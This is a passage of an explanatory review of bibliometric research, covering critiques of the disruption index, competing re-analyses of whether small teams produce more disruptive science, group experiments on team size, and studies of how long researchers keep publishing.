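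In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk tried another variant, which subtracts the paper's number of references from N_R. If the example paper has 20 references, its score after adding the popular one rises only from 0.02 to 2/80, or 0.025. The subtraction makes little difference when one reference has attracted most of the citations. In a 2024 review of the variants, Leibel and Bornmann concluded that the original index and its variants have "considerable limitations", which they share with many other bibliometric measures.

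Researchers have compared disruption scores with human judgements to find out whether a high score identifies important new work. Park and colleagues cite two such comparisons among the studies they say validate the index. Bornmann and colleagues (2020) compared several variants of the index with expert reviewers' assessments, and Bornmann and Tekles (2021) tested them on physics papers that experts had named as milestones. Prize-winning work also scores well on average, as the Nobel figures show, and 37 landmark patents averaged 0.270, compared with 0.123 for patents in general.

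These averages show that the index carries some information about originality, but not that a particular high-scoring paper is a breakthrough, because landmark papers are rare and ordinary ones can reach the same score in other ways. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, give the example of a paper cited by three later works. If two of them cite it but none of its references, and the third cites both, the paper scores 0.33, well above the Nobel average of 0.131.

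Lin, Li and Wu (2025) interpret the index more narrowly, as a measure of whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference. This fits the example with the popular paper, where 80 of the 90 papers that cite only the references cite the popular one. The example paper could score highly only if many authors began citing it instead. On this reading, a paper that cites only obscure work can easily score highly, while an original paper that cites a famous method in passing has little chance.

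### Why authors cite

Even a perfect citation database would not show why authors cite a paper. Larrègue and Gingras argue that choosing references is a complex social practice, in which authors may cite a paper to persuade readers or as a symbol for a familiar idea, and not only because they built on it. The index is the same whether later authors stop citing a paper's references because they have found something better or because they prefer a single convenient source.

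Larrègue and Gingras's main example is a study by Cui and colleagues (2026), who used the index to argue that scientists produce less disruptive work as they age, and that countries with younger scientists produce more of it. Cui and colleagues contrasted China and India with the United States and Britain. Larrègue and Gingras ranked all the countries in the same data. Iraq came first, with 57.5% of its papers scoring above zero, and Nigeria second, with 56%. India ranked 26th, with 34.3%, and China 66th, with 26.9%, even though scientists in China had on average been publishing for about as long as those in Iraq and Nigeria.

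Larrègue and Gingras doubt that Iraqi and Nigerian scientists are producing breakthroughs at such rates. They suggest that the index may reflect the citation habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or that authors there replace internationally known references with local ones. The ten countries with the highest shares published an average of 1,836 papers each, compared with 27,196 for the ten with the lowest shares. However, the ranking counts any score above zero as disruptive, no matter how small, so it is a poor test of claims about the top few per cent of papers. It is still good evidence that a paper can have a positive score without having overturned anything.

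Funk has acknowledged the general problem. Curry quotes him as saying that he would welcome measures that don't rely on citations, which are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure", namely ideas and knowledge.

### Breakthroughs that build on earlier work

Even a perfect measure of displacement could be a poor guide to progress. Larrègue and Gingras cite Wuestman and colleagues (2020), who found that most breakthroughs answer an existing question and fit the current literature. According to *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a blog post about a recent critique of disruption research, Krauss (2024) examined 761 major breakthroughs and found that virtually all of them developed cumulatively. If these findings are right, many important discoveries should score low on the index because later authors still need the earlier work.

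According to the critique that the post summarises, disruption is useful mainly when it removes an error. For example, Watson and Crick's model of DNA refuted Linus Pauling's proposal that it had three strands, and a failed replication can refute a mistaken result. On this view, a new approach that merely changes the subject is fragmentation, even if its followers stop citing what came before. The index scores such an approach the same as a refutation. It can also give a low score to a paper that carefully extends several others, because researchers who use the paper will probably keep citing the work it extends.

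## Re-analyses of team size and disruption

Teams grew over the same decades in which reference lists lengthened and disruption scores fell, so changes in how researchers cite could explain some or all of the link between team size and disruption. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) lists thirteen of the many checks that Wu and colleagues ran in 2019. These thirteen cover factors such as field, year, journal, topic and self-citation, but not the length of a paper's reference list.

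### A small effect that changes sign

Petersen and colleagues re-examined the question in 2025 with the same articles they had used to study the trend over time, counting citations over five years. They left out articles with more than 25 authors, and articles with fewer than 10 references because many of those are editorials or have incomplete records. Because typical scores differ between journals, they subtracted the average for the same journal and year from each article's score, then divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. They then adjusted for the number of references and citations.

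Disruption rose with team size from three authors upwards, and the estimated effect changed from negative to positive at eight authors. But disruption differed by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of two and teams of 25. In the same model, doubling the length of the reference list was associated with a change of about 0.10. Petersen and colleagues therefore describe the effect of team size as noise, too small to guide decisions about building a team.

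They also dropped the 0.66% of articles that scored five or more standard deviations from their journal's average, to keep a few extreme scores from dominating the result. But the most striking result from 2019 was that single authors had written far more than their share of the most disruptive papers, and a study of averages that leaves out the most extreme articles is a weak test of that.

### Small teams and short citation windows

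Lingfei Wu, the lead author of the 2019 study, also co-wrote the first reply. Lin and colleagues argued that Petersen and colleagues found a positive effect because they counted citations for only five years. Small teams' work tends to win recognition slowly, so a short window misses many of the citations that would show it displacing earlier work.

To test this, Lin and colleagues applied a regression from Petersen and colleagues' earlier paper to 1.9 million papers from six separate years between 1995 and 2019, counting citations up to 2020. The regression adjusts for references, citations and year. For papers from 2015, which had five years to collect citations, disruption rose with team size, as their critics had found. The turning point came with papers from 2010, which had ten years. For papers from 2000 and 1995, disruption fell as teams grew. The more elaborate model from the 2025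 paper also showed a rise for papers from 2015 and a fall for papers from 2000.

In these comparisons the papers with longer windows are also older, so the change of sign could be due to the period rather than the window. Lin and colleagues therefore scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over both five and twenty years, and report nearly the same results as in the other comparisons. (Their other counts stop in 2020, which would allow these papers only fifteen years, so "twenty" may be a slip.) This is their best evidence, because both windows cover the same papers. But they show the size of the effects only in charts, and don't discuss whether the negative effect at long windows is any larger than the positive one they set out to explain.

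### A multiverse of models

The two sides had used different databases, citation windows and adjustments, and nobody could tell which choice was responsible for the disagreement. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) addressed this problem with a multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the defensible options at each step, run the model for every combination, and examine the full spread of results.

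The analysis had six choices:

- which of five versions of the disruption index to use
- which of four citation windows to use
- whether to adjust for citations
- whether to adjust for references
- whether to exclude papers with extremely high counts of either
- whether to compare each author's papers only with one another

Together they give 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 models. The five versions of the index differ in how many of a paper's references a later paper must also cite to count towards N_B. The standard index requires one, and the strictest requires five, which excludes papers that mention a single predecessor in passing.

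Leibel and Bornmann used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, chosen because Web of Science had a full record of every reference in them. This avoids the problem of missing references but leaves a lopsided sample, with 81% of the papers in biology or medicine.

For the same papers, each additional author lowered the disruption score by 0.024 standard deviations under the 2019 study's choices and raised it by 0.006 under Petersen and colleagues' choices. Of the 320 estimates, 222 were negative and statistically significant, 38 were positive and significant, and 60 were not significant.

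Comparing authors only with themselves lowered the estimate by 0.0075 on average. Adjusting for citations raised it by 0.0049, while adjusting for references, which had received much of the attention, raised it by only 0.0013. Switching from the standard index to the strictest version raised it by 0.0077, more than the entire positive effect that Petersen and colleagues' choices had produced. Longer windows also raised the estimate slightly, whereas Lin and colleagues had found that they lowered it. The result for longer windows is an average over all 320 models, many of which adjust for neither references nor citations, so it doesn't refute the test on papers from 2005, but it suggests that the window's effect depends on the rest of the model.

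Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the models they considered hard to justify, keeping those that compare each author's papers with one another, adjust for citations and use a window of at least ten years. In 58 of the remaining 60 models, larger teams were significantly less disruptive, and in the other two the effect was not significant. On average, each additional author lowered the disruption score by 0.0091 standard deviations, which puts a team of seven about 0.05 below a team of two. For comparison, an author at the 90th percentile for disruptiveness was 0.30 above the median author. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive and developing work.

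Much of the agreement among the 60 models comes from how they were chosen, since comparing authors with themselves lowered estimates more than any other modelling choice. The conclusion that the effect is small is more secure. Even with the 2019 study's choices, which give a larger effect than any of the 60 models, the estimated gap between teams of two and seven is only 0.12 standard deviations. As in the 2025 re-analysis, though, these are average differences, so they are weak evidence about the rare papers at the top of the scale.

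### Deleting references to equalise the lists

Huang and Xie went further, arguing in an October 2026 preprint that the original finding is backwards. They analysed 47 million OpenAlex papers published before 2020 with at least five references and at least one citation. They reproduced the decline in disruption with team size, but also showed that the average score drops steeply as reference lists lengthen to about 30 items and stays near zero after that. The curve has much the same shape for teams of every size. If larger teams cite more, that alone would lower their scores.

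To remove the difference, Huang and Xie used single-author papers as the baseline, because these were the most likely to have very short reference lists. They randomly deleted references from the papers of each larger team size until the distribution of list lengths matched that of single-author papers, then recalculated every score. They repeated the deletion twelve times and averaged the results. In the original data, disruption fell with team size whether they counted citations over 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 years or with no time limit. After the deletions, it rose with team size in all six cases. The main version of this test covers papers from before 1990, so that every paper had thirty years to collect citations.

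In the original data, disruption scores fell with team size even over two- and five-year windows, so a short window doesn't produce a positive effect by itself. It seems to produce one only when combined with adjustments for references and citations.

The deletion test has two weaknesses. Deleting references raises scores automatically, and Huang and Xie deleted them only from papers by teams. Suppose a later paper cites both a team's paper and one of that paper's references. Deleting the reference moves the later paper from N_B to N_F, as though it had not cited the earlier work. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors a paper has as well as how many, and they present the test as a diagnosis of the index, not a causal estimate.

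The other weakness concerns how much the lists differ in length. In the 1980s, according to the paper's supplement, single-author papers averaged 24.7 references, four-author papers 20.1, and papers by ten or more authors 22.3. Some single authors write long reviews, which raise the average, so single authors could still have more papers with very short lists. But Huang and Xie describe no separate matching for papers from before 1990. If they matched list lengths only across the full sample, where team papers are on average more recent, they may have deleted too many references from the older team papers, which alone could tilt the slope upwards. A simpler test would compare small and large teams whose papers already have the same number of references.

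### The one-reference index

Huang and Xie also propose a new measure, the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D. It compares a paper with one of its references at a time. For a reference r, the score is

d_r = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

where N_F now counts later papers that cite the focal paper but not r, N_B counts those that cite both, and N_R counts those that cite r but not the focal paper. The paper's 1D score is the average over all R of its references:

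1D = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_R) / R

An extra reference now adds one score to the average instead of adding its citations to a single large denominator. Huang and Xie estimated each paper's average from 30 random draws from its reference list.

On this measure, disruption rose with team size, from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The rise appeared in all four broad areas of science, in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, and with every citation window. Its size is uncertain, because the two averages differ by 0.06 but a figure caption in the supplement gives the rise as 0.019. The standard deviation between papers is 0.152, so the effect is about 0.39 standard deviations if the rise is 0.06 and about 0.12 if it is 0.019.

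### What the tests on prize-winning papers measure

To check that 1D measures something real, Huang and Xie tested whether it could pick out papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. They used six lists: papers behind Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards and Lasker Awards, milestone papers from the *Physical Review* journals, *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, and computer science papers that won "test of time" awards. For each list they calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen paper from the list scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

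The AUC for 1D was between 0.94 and 0.98 on every list. For the standard index it ranged from 0.26 to 0.79, and on two lists the recognised papers usually scored lower than the ordinary ones. Huang and Xie tested whether 1D merely reflected how many references a paper has, and found that this number alone gave an AUC between 0.31 and 0.65. They report no such test for the number of citations, which is a more obvious alternative explanation.

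A paper's 1D score depends heavily on how often later papers cite it. Suppose two papers cite the same reference, which 100 later papers also cite. The first paper has 1,000 citations. Of the papers that cite it, 50 also cite the reference and 950 don't, and another 50 papers cite only the reference. Its score against that reference is (950 − 50) / 1,050, or 0.86. The second paper has 10 citations. Of the papers that cite it, five also cite the reference and five don't, and another 95 papers cite only the reference. Its score is (5 − 5) / 105, or 0.

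The famous paper would score high even if every paper citing the reference also cited it. In that case, 100 papers would cite both and 900 would cite only the famous paper, so the score would still be (900 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.8. The fact that few of the papers citing the famous paper also cite the reference therefore doesn't show that it left the reference behind. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), a reply to Huang and Xie, gives the general rule. If a paper has N citations and its reference has C, the score cannot fall below 1 − 2C/N, so it can be negative only when C is more than half of N.

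Prize-winning papers have far more citations than most of the 41 million papers in the comparison group, some of which have only one. They would therefore score highly on 1D whether or not they displaced earlier work, and a plain citation count would probably identify them well too. Huang and Xie cite Wei and colleagues (2020), who found that Nobel papers were much more highly cited than similar papers but no more disruptive on the standard index. The tests show that 1D can identify important papers, but they are poor evidence that it can distinguish disruptive papers from developing ones, because the prizes are given for both.

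The same difficulty affects the result on team size. Papers by larger teams collect more citations, and Huang and Xie did not adjust the team-size comparison for that. They acknowledge that 1D still rises with the number of references. Their sample also excludes uncited papers, which make up 39% of otherwise usable single-author papers and 14.5% of those by ten or more authors, so the remaining single-author papers are a more select group. Larger teams may well be more disruptive, but a convincing test would need to compare papers from the same year and field with similar numbers of citations and references.

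### The reply to Huang and Xie

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with the 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation that Wu and colleagues used as their example of developing work. The paper reported a condensate made from sodium atoms, a few months after another group made one from rubidium. In Lin and colleagues' data, it scores −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on 1D.

The difference comes from treating every reference equally. The sodium paper scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper, which has more than 5,000 citations, and −0.04 against a similar experiment with lithium, which has more than 2,000. It scores +0.89 and +0.96 against papers on two earlier trapping methods, which have about 350 and 150 citations. The plain average of these four scores is about 0.3, but the average weighted by each reference's citations is about −0.3. Most reference lists contain a few famous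 works and many obscure ones, so the obscure ones tend to determine the plain average. Huang and Xie define a version of 1D that weights references by their citations, but they base their results on the unweighted version.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers. The standard index gave 107 of them negative scores, and 1D gave 106 of those positive scores. Ignoring the sign of the standard index, so that −0.5 and +0.5 counted the same, raised its AUC for Nobel papers from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. The standard index therefore did better on the prize test when it no longer distinguished disruption from development.

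Lin and colleagues then ran the simpler test, comparing papers with the same number of references. They used 9.4 million articles from 1900 to 2015 and counted citations up to 2025. Among articles with 20, 30 or 40 references, teams were more likely than single authors to be in the lowest 5% on the standard index, and teams of ten or more were especially likely to be.

This supports half of the 2019 claim, that large teams develop existing ideas. The other half, that small teams disrupt, concerns the highest disruption scores, for which Lin and colleagues give no matching figures. They also describe no adjustment for year, although their sample spans more than a century in which teams grew and citation habits changed. They report no consistent relationship between the standard index and the length of reference lists, which conflicts with the steep fall that Huang and Xie found in the same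 database. Both papers are preprints from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to find out why the results differ.

### How the studies compare

The evidence that small teams are more disruptive on average is now weak. On the standard index, the best-adjusted estimates are small and differ in sign, and the one large effect in the opposite direction comes from a measure that favours highly cited papers. The claim about the most disruptive few per cent of papers remains largely untested with the newer adjustments. The results for patents and software also remain largely untested with them, because all the re-analyses used publications. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors would make a project more disruptive, since team size may stand in for resources, choice of topic or range of skills.

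| Study | Papers | Citation window | Method | Result for larger teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2019 | 24.2 million, 1954–2014 | Up to 2014 | Standard index, with checks by field, year, topic and author | Less disruptive |
| Petersen and colleagues, 2025 | 7.8 million, 1995–2015 | 5 years | Adjusted for journal, year, references and citations | Positive effect from eight authors; 0.09 standard deviations between 2 and 25 authors |
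| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 1.9 million in the main test, 1995–2019 | 1 to 25 years | Adjusted for year, references and citations | More disruptive at 5 years, less at 20 and 25; sizes shown only in charts |
| Leibel and Bornmann, 2025 | 108,322, 2000–2005 | 10 years or more in the preferred models | 320 models, then 60 that compare authors with themselves and adjust for citations | Less disruptive by 0.0091 standard deviations per author |
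| Huang and Xie, 2026 | 47 million, before 2020 | 2 to 30 years, and unlimited | Random deletion of references; one-reference index | More disruptive; 1D rises from 0.19 to 0.25 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2026 | 9.4 million, 1900–2015 | Up to 2025 | Standard index at equal numbers of references | More often in the lowest 5% |

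## What correlations and group experiments show about cause

Even if researchers agreed on one index and one set of adjustments, they would know only how papers by small teams differ from papers by large ones. A funder or laboratory head needs to know what would happen if the same people worked on the same question in a smaller team or for longer. Each project happens once, with one team and one duration, so nobody can observe how it would have gone otherwise. Researchers have to compare it with other projects instead, and publication data rarely contain a good match.

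### Why published papers make poor comparisons

The research question often determines the size of the team. A mathematician can work on a conjecture alone, but a drug trial needs doctors at several hospitals, a statistician and someone to manage the data. If trials score lower on disruption than proofs, cutting a trial's staff to one person would not raise its score, because one person could not run the trial. Adjusting for field removes the difference between mathematics and medicine, but not the difference between a trial and a short theoretical paper in the same medical field.

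The same problem affects evidence in favour of large teams. Huang and Xie found that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same broad field and decade. Some of those prizes went to experiments that no small team could have run. A few huge collaborations can also dominate an average. Among the 468 Nobel papers that Huang and Xie used to test their index, one paper with 1,000 authors would raise the mean by about two authors.

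Where people work also affects team size and results. Leibel and Bornmann note that large teams are more common in China than elsewhere, and that small teams might look more disruptive because they happen to work under national or institutional policies that encourage risky research. Neither their models nor the two studies they tried to reconcile can rule this out.

Author lists can also misstate who did the work. A paper may list a department head who contributed only laboratory space and omit the technician who ran every assay. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar uncertainty about online volunteers who mapped typhoon damage in the Philippines in 2012. Thirty-two people registered, but only 18 user names appear in the list of reports. The others may have checked reports or done nothing, so the real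 size of the team was between 18 and 32.

Failed projects often go unpublished, which distorts comparisons of small and large teams' papers if the two abandon projects at different rates. Suppose 100 two-person projects and 100 ten-person projects each produce 10 highly original results. The pairs abandon 50 of their other projects without publishing, while the large teams abandon only 10 because their funders insist on a report. Original results then make up 20% of the pairs' papers and 11% of the large teams' papers, although projects of both sizes were equally likely to produce one.

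Comparing each researcher's papers with one another does not hold the project constant, because the same person may take different projects to different teams. This method also counts a paper once for each author who has other papers in the sample. In Leibel and Bornmann's study, 108,322 papers became 403,322 entries. They acknowledge that this repetition makes their estimates look more precise than they are. The statistical significance of 58 of their 60 preferred models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though the estimates may still be accurate.

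### The dispute over controls

Researchers adjust for other differences between papers to make them more comparable, but some adjustments remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. The main example is adjusting for the number of references. Suppose papers by two people average 20 references and a disruption score of 0.020, while papers by eight people average 30 references and a score of 0.005. Suppose also that every ten extra references lower the score by 0.010. The raw gap is 0.015, and adjusting for references reduces it to 0.005.

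Either figure could be right, depending on why larger teams cite more. Eight specialists may cite more because each draws on a different literature and the project builds on all of it. The longer reference list would then be a **mediator**, a step through which team size affects disruption, and adjusting for it would wrongly remove two-thirds of the effect. But if the extra references are added only as a courtesy and distort the index, adjusting for them removes a bias and 0.005 is the better estimate. If both are partly true, the effect lies between the two figures.

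Leibel and Bornmann could not decide between the two views, so they ran their models both ways. They cite Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper proposing the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output and citations, as a possible case of mediation. The paper listed only six references and started a new line of research. An author with a radically new idea may have little to cite.

Huang and Xie provide evidence that at least some of the link is distortion. When they shuffled the citations at random, scores still fell as reference lists grew. They also found that, within the same decade, larger teams cite roughly half a reference more for each step up in team size. These results show that the distortion can affect comparisons between teams, but longer reference lists may still be relevant to how large teams work.

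Leibel and Bornmann treat citation counts as a confounder they must adjust for, because citation inflation affects the counts and because highly cited papers are not especially disruptive. But a confounder has to influence team size or share a cause with it, and papers are cited only after the team has finished. Publication year could influence both team size and citations, but the models already adjust for year. Citations are an outcome, and comparing only papers with the same outcome can create a difference that did not exist before.

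Suppose that small and large teams each write 1,000 papers, of which 100 are original, and that every original paper becomes highly cited. Large teams get more publicity, so 30% of their other 900 papers also become highly cited, compared with 10% for small teams. The small teams then have 190 highly cited papers, of which 53% are original, and the large teams have 370, of which 27% are original. Among highly cited papers, small teams look about twice as original, even though both groups wrote the same number of original papers.

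In practice the bias could run in either direction. Adjusting for citations moved Leibel and Bornmann's estimates in favour of large teams, the opposite of what happens in this example. Leaving citations out isn't clearly better, because the disruption index is calculated from them.

### Why long projects look better than they are

Project length is even harder to study, because how well a project is going often determines how long it lasts. Suppose a funder starts 100 projects, each with a 20% chance of an early success, and extends only the ones that succeed. About 20 projects get more time and the rest close. Anyone comparing the two groups later will find that every long project succeeded and every short one failed, although the extensions caused none of the successes.

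Counting only results that come after the extension doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that 50 of the projects are promising, with a 30% chance of success in any year, and 50 are unpromising, with a 10% chance. After the first year the funder extends the 20 successful projects, of which 15 are promising and 5 are not. The other 80 teams carry on in their spare time with the same chances as before. In the second year, 25% of the extended projects succeed, compared with about 19% of the others. The extension again made no difference, and the gap arose because the funder had picked better projects.

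A fair test would extend a random half of the 20 early successes. If random assignment isn't possible, the closest substitute is a regression discontinuity at the funding cutoff. Correlations with team size can mislead in the same way as correlations with project length, because good early results make it easier to recruit people.

### An experiment on crisis mapping

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Mao and colleagues used the 2012 typhoon for an experiment on team size. They randomly assigned 258 people from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online jobs for pay, to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had an hour to read the same 1,567 tweets, record every report of damage and locate it on a map. Members earned between $6 and $15 an hour depending on their team's performance, but only for the time they were active, so leaving the work to others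 cost them money.

Mao and colleagues scored the maps against a list of 49 verified events. Precision (P) is the share of a team's reports that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of the 49 events that the team found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A team that reported 40 events, 20 of them correct, would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 20/49, or 0.41, and a score of 0.45.

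Larger teams made better maps, as one might expect from the extra labour, though many of their members complained that there were too many people to coordinate. Effort per person was about 30% lower in the largest teams than among people working alone. Members of large teams also spent about half as much of their effort on classifying damage, which takes thought, and about 50% more on the simpler task of clicking to discard irrelevant tweets.

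Mao and colleagues tested whether working together helped by comparing real teams with "synthetic teams", which they built by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. For small amounts of labour, the synthetic teams generally did better, but the synthetic teams' scores peaked at about eight person-hours and then fell. Real teams of 16 or more had an average score of 0.535, compared with 0.348 for synthetic teams of that size. The synthetic teams found more of the events but accumulated everybody's errors, which members of a real team could correct.

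The large teams' advantage depends partly on how the pooling worked. Nobody edited the pooled reports, and having 15 people work separately while a sixteenth checked the results might have closed much of the gap. The samples were also small, with only four teams of 16 and four of 32. Every synthetic team came from the same 18 people, so the largest ones were nearly identical.

### Experiments on different tasks

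The benefit of working together also depends on the task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues asked people to assign students to dormitory rooms, making the students as satisfied as possible while obeying rules about who could live near whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. First, 1,200 people did some of these tasks alone. Then 828 of them took part in a second round, in which 591 were randomly assigned to groups of three and 237 to work alone. Everyone in the second round did five tasks in random order, each at a different level of complexity, and had up to ten minutes for each.

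Almaatouq and colleagues compared each group with one of three people working separately, chosen either at random or for having done best in the first round. Overall, groups found better solutions than the randomly chosen person but slightly worse ones than the first-round top scorer. On complex tasks, groups were faster than both, and on the most complex tasks they were as fast as the fastest individual. Groups were also more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex tasks, but not on simple ones.

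Efficiency here means the score divided by elapsed time, not by total labour. Suppose a group of three scores 90 in four minutes and one person scores 88 in six. The group earns 22.5 points a minute and the individual 14.7, but the group used twelve minutes of labour, so it earned only 7.5 points per minute of labour. Groups are therefore attractive when a deadline is close, but a funder paying salaries could prefer individuals. Every group had three members, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger groups would have done better.

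*The Task Space* (2026) describes a broader experiment, in which 1,231 people worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. Each group was compared with the same number of people working separately. Groups beat a randomly chosen one of those people in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best of them in only 26%. As complexity increased, the advantage of small groups over a random individual again grew on the room task, but it shrank in a game of Whac-a-Mole. The 2021 result therefore seems to hold for the room task, but not for complex work in general.

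Groups did best when members could easily check an answer, as with anagrams, and badly on moral dilemmas, where they could not. If this carries over to research, extra people should help more with testing possible proofs than with deciding which question is worth asking. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the pattern comes from comparing 20 tasks that differed in many ways at once. Groups also did well on some creative tasks. When asked for ways to sort foods into categories, they produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But three or six people working separately might have produced more in total.

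### How far the experiments are from research

In all three experiments, participants worked briefly on a question someone else had chosen and got a score. Researchers spend much of their time deciding what to ask, and they may not know for years whether their answer was good. Nobody used the participants' work in a later project, so the experiments can't show whether small or large teams produce work that others build on. The experiments are better evidence about effort, coordination and the correction of mistakes.

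The short sessions may also have put large teams at a disadvantage. Mao and colleagues suggest that an hour was too little time for inexperienced people to develop a useful division of labour. The volunteer organisation that mapped the real typhoon began as a single team without specialised roles and only later split into groups for monitoring, locating and verifying reports. *The Task Space* similarly cautions that laboratory tasks are short and self-contained and need little training, while teams in real organisations do specialised work within long projects.

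An experiment on research itself would need to keep the budget the same, for example by funding either one team of 15 or three teams of five. Applicants would have to submit plans for both arrangements before being randomly assigned to one, or they would choose questions to suit the team they expected to get. The funder would then have to follow every project for years, including those that never published. The cause of any difference would still be somewhat uncertain, because three teams can try three different questions while one large team may pursue only one.

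## Career records: short-career authors and changes of topic

Publication records can cover decades of a researcher's career, unlike short group experiments. They show that many authors publish in a field only briefly, and that some who stay in research switch topics.

### How long researchers keep publishing

Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018), in *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, traced researchers in astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century. The sample contained more than 100,000 people in Web of Science, according to The Scientist's *Scientists Don’t Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*. Researchers entered a field when they first published in one of its principal journals, and left when they stopped publishing there. For each cohort (everyone who entered in the same year), survival after t years is

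S(t) = 1 − (number who left within t years) / (number who entered)

The half-life is the time it takes for S(t) to fall to 0.5. If 200 people enter a field in one year and 100 of them have left seven years later, the half-life is seven years. Milojević and colleagues found that the half-life fell from 35 years in the 1960s to 5 years in the 2010s.

Even the five-year figure leaves out the shortest careers, because Milojević and colleagues calculated survival only for authors who continued after their first publication. A transient author is a researcher whose publishing career in a field ends within a few years of its start, though Price and Gürsey, who introduced the word "transients" in 1976, used it for people who publish a single paper. According to figures from the Milojević study quoted in IPBiz's blog post *PNAS paper on the rise of the temporary workforce in science* (2018), single-paper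 authors made up about a quarter of authors in astronomy and 50–70% in ecology and robotics.

The share of researchers who never led a publication rose from 25% to 60% over the same half-century. Milojević and colleagues found a statistically significant link between researchers' early productivity and whether they stayed, but early productivity, citations and collaboration did not reliably predict who would stay. For example, suppose that 55% of productive newcomers stay for ten years, compared with 45% of the rest. A funder who predicted that the productive ones would stay and the others would leave would be wrong 45% of the time.

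Sidelmann and Grimstrup (2025), in *Competition and survival in modern academia*, criticise the 2018 study for mixing theorists with experimenters, whose teams and publishing habits differ, and for measuring careers only through a list of principal journals. They instead followed 30,149 authors in theoretical high-energy physics through all their journal articles in OpenAlex, on any subject. Nearly everyone who began before the 1980s was still publishing more than a decade later, but by the 2010s half or fewer were. In this narrower group, early productivity and collaboration did become reliable predictors of survival as careers shortened. The latest figures may exaggerate the fall, because the data end in 2020 and a physicist who paused in 2017 looks the same as one who quit.

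Sidelmann and Grimstrup also summarise a study by Kwiek and Szymula, who examined 16 disciplines in 38 OECD countries. About half of the physicists who began publishing in 2000 or 2010 had left within a decade. The losses were exponential, so roughly the same share of the remaining authors left each year, which works out at about 7%. Attrition was similar in the two cohorts, but two cohorts are too few to show a long-term trend.

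### The continuously publishing core

Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, used a stricter test, searching Scopus for authors who had published something every year from 1996 to 2011. Of about 15.2 million authors, 150,608 had done so, or just under 1%. These authors wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all papers from the period and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations (2,778 of 3,190).

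The 1% figure is a poor measure of attrition, because nobody who started after 1996 or retired before 2011 could qualify. The 87% figure is also easy to misread as the core's share of the work. If core members filled 15% of the places in author lists at random, about 80% of ten-author papers would include at least one of them.

Ioannidis and colleagues also looked at 73,145 authors who fell outside the core only because they missed one year. These authors had a median of 712 citations, compared with 1,536 for the core, but they had written fewer papers, 53 compared with 94. Among authors with the same number of papers, core members still tended to be cited more if they had written over 50, but there was no discernible difference below 50. Publishing every year may therefore be more a sign of success than a cause of it. For example, the head of a large laboratory will seldom miss a year, because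 someone there is usually finishing a paper.

These data also appear to conflict with the claim that careers are shortening. Of the authors who began or resumed publishing in 1997, 6.9% published every year for at least five years, compared with 9.4% of those who began or resumed in 2003. Larger teams could explain both trends, since they bring in more junior authors who soon leave and give those who stay more chances to appear on a paper each year.

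### What the records miss

Someone who stops publishing may still be doing research. In a letter about the 2018 study, S. M. Hanlon objected that people who leave research for other careers in science are still scientists. Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, in *Reply to Hanlon*, agreed that such people make important contributions, and said their claim was only about the length of publishing careers. They also repeated the analysis with all biology journals instead of the main ecology journals, to allow for ecologists who had moved elsewhere in biology. The half-life still fell, from over 30 years for people who entered in 1981 to about 10 years for those who entered in 2001.

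The jobs of people with doctorates show how much a publication database can miss. *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* covers 781 neuroscientists who had finished their training. About 51% held research-focused academic jobs, and another 17% did research outside universities, where they may publish little or nothing. (The analysis left out 52 people with jobs outside science, so both percentages are slightly too high.)

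Researchers on short contracts can still have long careers. Menard and Shinton (2022), in *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts*, cite an estimate that a third of university researchers in the United Kingdom have worked on temporary contracts for more than ten years. A researcher on a fifth two-year contract may know a subject better than a permanent professor who has just started working on it.

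Matching names is another source of error. A database may split one person's papers between two records, which turns one long career into two short ones, or merge two people with the same name, which can make two short careers look like a long one. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 members of their core by hand and found that each was a single person. They also checked 20 authors outside the core. Thirteen records were correct, two belonged to people who had other records but would still not have been in the core with those included, and five had names too common for the check to be conclusive. These errors probably don't affect the size of the core much, but they matter more for counts of people who publish once.

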